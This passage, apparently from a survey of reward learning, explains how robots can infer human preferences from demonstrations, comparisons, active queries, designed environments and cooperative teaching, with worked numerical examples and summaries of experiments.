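Bıyık and colleagues' method, DemPref, starts with one or more demonstrations, uses them to form a distribution over the weights of known features, and then asks the person to make comparisons. The demonstrations give a rough idea of what the person wants, and the questions fill in details. After seeing someone carry a cup around a laptop, a robot doesn't need to ask whether to avoid the laptop, but can ask how far away to stay. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) describes an earlier version of DemPref.

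Bıyık and colleagues also prove that this order is best. A demonstration the learner did not choose gives the same information whenever it arrives. But a question can be more informative if the learner chooses it after seeing the demonstration, because the learner can avoid asking about what the demonstration already revealed. The total information is therefore at least as high with the demonstration first.

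This argument is sound for a single question but weaker for a series of questions chosen one at a time, because picking the most informative question at each step does not always produce the most informative series. In the simulations, which used one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first gave slightly but consistently better results in all four tasks.

Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. In a driving task, one demonstration and 10 questions gave the learner as accurate an estimate as 30 questions alone. Matching that combination without a demonstration took 35 questions in a lunar landing task and 20 in a task with a robot arm.

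They then tested the method with 15 people and a real robot arm, which had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and Bayesian IRL, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had picked these numbers so that both methods would do about equally well with a simulated person. The robot then performed the task in a different layout.

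People said the robot did the task better when trained with DemPref than with IRL, and they preferred DemPref for future use. Both differences were statistically significant. Many had found it hard to steer the arm from a keyboard, which made their demonstrations poor. In several cases, IRL also put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, so when the obstacle was closer in the test layout, the robot did not attempt to reach the goal.

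But people did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. The system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes in total. Nobody in the study trained a robot with questions alone, so the results don't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

The proof about order does not apply when the learner can also choose the demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues simulated this case in eight grid worlds. In each of ten rounds, the learner could ask for either a comparison or a demonstration with a start and goal it had picked. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, and comparisons were better later. Using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. The test slightly favoured demonstrations, because it scored them by their average result and comparisons by their worst. It also counted each as one round,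 although a demonstration usually takes a person more effort.

### When one source misleads the learner

Adding demonstrations can make the combined estimate worse. In the simulated robot-arm task, DemPref learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. A planning program produced these demonstrations from the true reward function. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for this task, so the extra ones made the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

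Their formula may also have contributed. It scores each set of weights by the return those weights give the demonstration, but leaves out the sum over the alternatives. Suppose every possible trajectory totals 5 on some feature. The person couldn't have avoided that total, so her demonstration is no evidence of whether she likes the feature. Without the sum, however, each demonstration makes a weight of 1 on the feature 1.2 times as likely relative to a weight of −1, and five make it 2.7 times as likely. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis raised the same objection to the 2007 Bayesian IRL method.

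A demonstration can also mislead when the person performs the task exactly as she intended. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence from Basu and colleagues (2017) that people want an automated car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Suppose a driver stays 2 seconds behind the car in front but wants an automated car to stay 3 seconds behind. If the learner treats every demonstration and every answer as an equally reliable estimate of what she wants, four demonstrations and one answer average 2.2 seconds, whereas the answer alone would have given 3. With forty demonstrations the average falls to 2.02, and the learner is also much more confident in it.

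Lowering β for demonstrations limits the damage, but it treats a consistent difference as random error. The learner could instead estimate the difference between how she drives and how she wants to be driven, but it would have to assume that her answers are the ones to trust.

### Choosing what to observe

A learner can influence what it observes without asking for comparisons. In *active IRL*, it picks a state and asks the person what she would do there. The best states to ask about are those where the remaining candidate reward functions imply different actions. With four possible actions, each answer gives at most 2 bits of information.

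Active IRL, which asks a person what she would do in chosen states, is useful for states that seldom occur, such as a car starting to skid. However, unless someone recreates the skid in a simulator, the driver has to imagine it, and her answer may differ from what she would do. Active IRL also cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, because it can reveal at most the person's complete policy in one environment.

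To learn more, the learner can change the task. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person brings the same private rewards to every task, such as a liking for courtesy on the road, while each task adds a known reward of its own. If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs very few demonstrations:

1. In every state except one, give the person two actions: stay there for good, or move for good to a reference state with a reward of 0.
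2. Add a known bonus or penalty to the reward for staying in each state.
3. Observe in which states she stays. In those states, her private reward plus the bonus must be at least 0.
4. Adjust each bonus to halve the range of private rewards that are still possible, and repeat.

If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine each one to within 0.01. The number needed grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the number of states.

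The number of demonstrations is so small because each one is a complete policy. In a world with 1,000 states, seven demonstrations contain about 7,000 choices. Each choice works like an answer to one of Regan and Boutilier's bound queries, except that the person answers by acting, and a single mistaken choice can mislead the learner just as a single wrong answer can. The learner must also know how much the bonus is worth to the person relative to her private rewards.

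Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can't choose its tasks. In each task it proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal would lose her more than ε. The learner keeps a region of possible weights in the shape of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and acts on the weights at its centre. Each correction rules out half of the region. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left and continues from its centre. With d features, the number of mistakes is at most

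2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε).

For a permitted loss of 0.1, on a scale where the private part of a return lies between −1 and 1, this limit is about 270 mistakes with 5 features and 4,400 with 20. In the worst case, any method will make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete policies, the limit also grows with 1/ε².

This guarantee covers mistakes and doesn't ensure that the learner discovers the person's rewards. If the same task keeps returning, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never learn anything more. The person also has to check every proposal and put up with the mistakes. Amin and colleagues argue that a poor policy shouldn't count as a mistake if the person fails to notice the problem. That seems reasonable for a matter of taste, but not for a hidden danger, which she may miss because her attention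 is limited.

A learner can also change the outcomes of a person's actions. Watching someone in a second environment can resolve ambiguity that remains in the first, so the learner must choose which environment to use. In the example of the two rooms, suppose the learner considers the woman's true rewards and the rival ones equally likely, and locks the door for one step. She would push the locked door 38% of the time under the true rewards and almost always under the rival ones. Her choice gives an average of 0.42 bits of information about which rewards are hers, while any number of choices with the door open gives none.

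She gives up some value for this information. Leaving at once would have been worth 9 to her, while waiting for that step and leaving on the next is worth 8.6, and pushing the locked door first is worth 8.1.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this idea into a general method. One algorithm selects informative environments for the demonstrator, and another infers a single reward function from all the demonstrations. In its experiments, the learned rewards were more robust to changed transition probabilities than those from other IRL and imitation methods. A learner that works alongside a person can also change her environment through its own actions, such as holding the door shut. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies this situation and proves that ideal environments for learning rewards exist.

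### People who know that they are teaching

So far, the person demonstrates a task as she would normally do it. If she knows that a robot is learning from her, she may do better to act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only she knows what it is, so she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn from her.

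In their example, the person and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. A robot that expects her to act this way would see two staples, conclude that she prefers staples, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

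To find when teaching is worthwhile, we compare the total value over both turns. Making two staples leads to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. Making one of each is therefore better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by the same reasoning, better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

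The robot can misread a person by taking her teaching for ordinary behaviour. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.45 to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ = 0.55. If she makes one of each to teach the robot, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. Its next action is still right, but if it later has to choose between 90 paperclips and 90 staples, it will value them equally, although the staples are worth 9 more to her.

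Second, the robot may mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching. If θ = 0.49 and she makes two staples without thinking about the robot, the robot concludes that θ is below 0.446. Suppose it must later choose between 105 paperclips and 90 staples. It picks the staples, although the paperclips are worth 5.55 more to her. It sees no reason to ask first, because paperclips would be better only if θ were above 0.46, which it has ruled out. A robot that expected ordinary behaviour would also lean towards staples, but it would know that θ might be as high as 0.5, so it might ask first.

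Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the first kind of mismatch in a simulated navigation task. They compared an ordinary demonstrator, who maximised her own reward, with a teacher, who took the robot's learning into account. The robot used maximum entropy IRL, so it always assumed ordinary behaviour. Across 500 random reward functions with 3 features and 500 with 10, the teacher's demonstrations led to significantly lower regret. In one example, the ordinary demonstrator went straight to the best location and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the teacher visited both good locations.

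Teaching can therefore help even if the robot doesn't recognise it. The study did not test the opposite mismatch, where the robot expects teaching but the person behaves ordinarily, which could be more harmful here. A robot that expected a tour of the good locations would see the person stay in one location and conclude that the other was worthless.

Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the person was fairly consistent but not perfect. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfection predicts the same path for many different reward functions, so the teacher can't show it which one is hers.

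Finding the best pair of strategies means solving a POMDP, which is slow. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the computation and removed the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In the larger problems that could then be solved, the person still acted to teach the robot, and the robot achieved a higher reward for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

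Amin and colleagues note that cooperative IRL considers only one environment, so some of the ambiguity of ordinary IRL remains no matter how willing the person is to teach.

### Mixing kinds of feedback and environments

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a teacher who can choose both the environments and the kinds of feedback. They first compare four kinds of feedback in a single grid world, assuming the teacher makes no errors. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow down the possible rewards the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and switching the robot off.

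The order changes because a demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as every other trajectory from the same start, which is a lot to learn at once. But it doesn't show how the rejected trajectories compare with each other, or how trajectories from different starts compare. Comparisons can eventually cover all of these. (With a single feature, both kinds of data can reveal only whether the person likes or dislikes it, so comparisons then have no advantage.)

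Even unlimited feedback of every kind may leave ambiguity if all trajectories in the environment are alike in some respect that matters elsewhere. The teacher therefore first lists every inequality between trajectories that feedback could reveal in any of the training environments. It then picks environments one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most new inequalities, and afterwards picks pieces of feedback in the same way.

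Larian and colleagues compared this teacher with one that gave the same amount of feedback at random. They used two sets of 50 small worlds, one set with lava and one without, and kept 10 worlds in each set for testing. With the first teacher, the learner's regret in the test worlds was zero for every kind of feedback in the set without lava, and close to zero in the set with lava. Random teaching left more regret in both sets.

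With demonstrations alone, the selective teacher got better results while using fewer environments than the random teacher. It used an average of 4.3 worlds without lava, compared with 5.2 for the random teacher. In the lava worlds, the averages were 5.5 and 7.1.

How much the learner could learn from each kind of feedback also depended on how the teacher selected it. With random selection in the lava worlds, switching the robot off was more informative than comparisons, because the robot was usually about to enter lava when the teacher stopped it, while two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched lava.

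The teacher in these experiments already knew the true reward function and how every training world worked. The results therefore show how much well-chosen feedback can teach. A learner that doesn't yet know the person's preferences would find it harder to choose that feedback.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine comparisons and demonstrations to separate what a value means in a particular setting, expressed as a reward function for that value, from how much weight each agent gives it. A single reward function mixes the two together. For example, two people might agree about which routes are safe but disagree about how much extra travel time they would accept for safety.

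They test the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated travellers in a road network based on Shanghai's. The values in the road network are correlated, as cost and travel time are in records of real trips. This correlation makes it harder to learn how much weight a traveller gives to each value.
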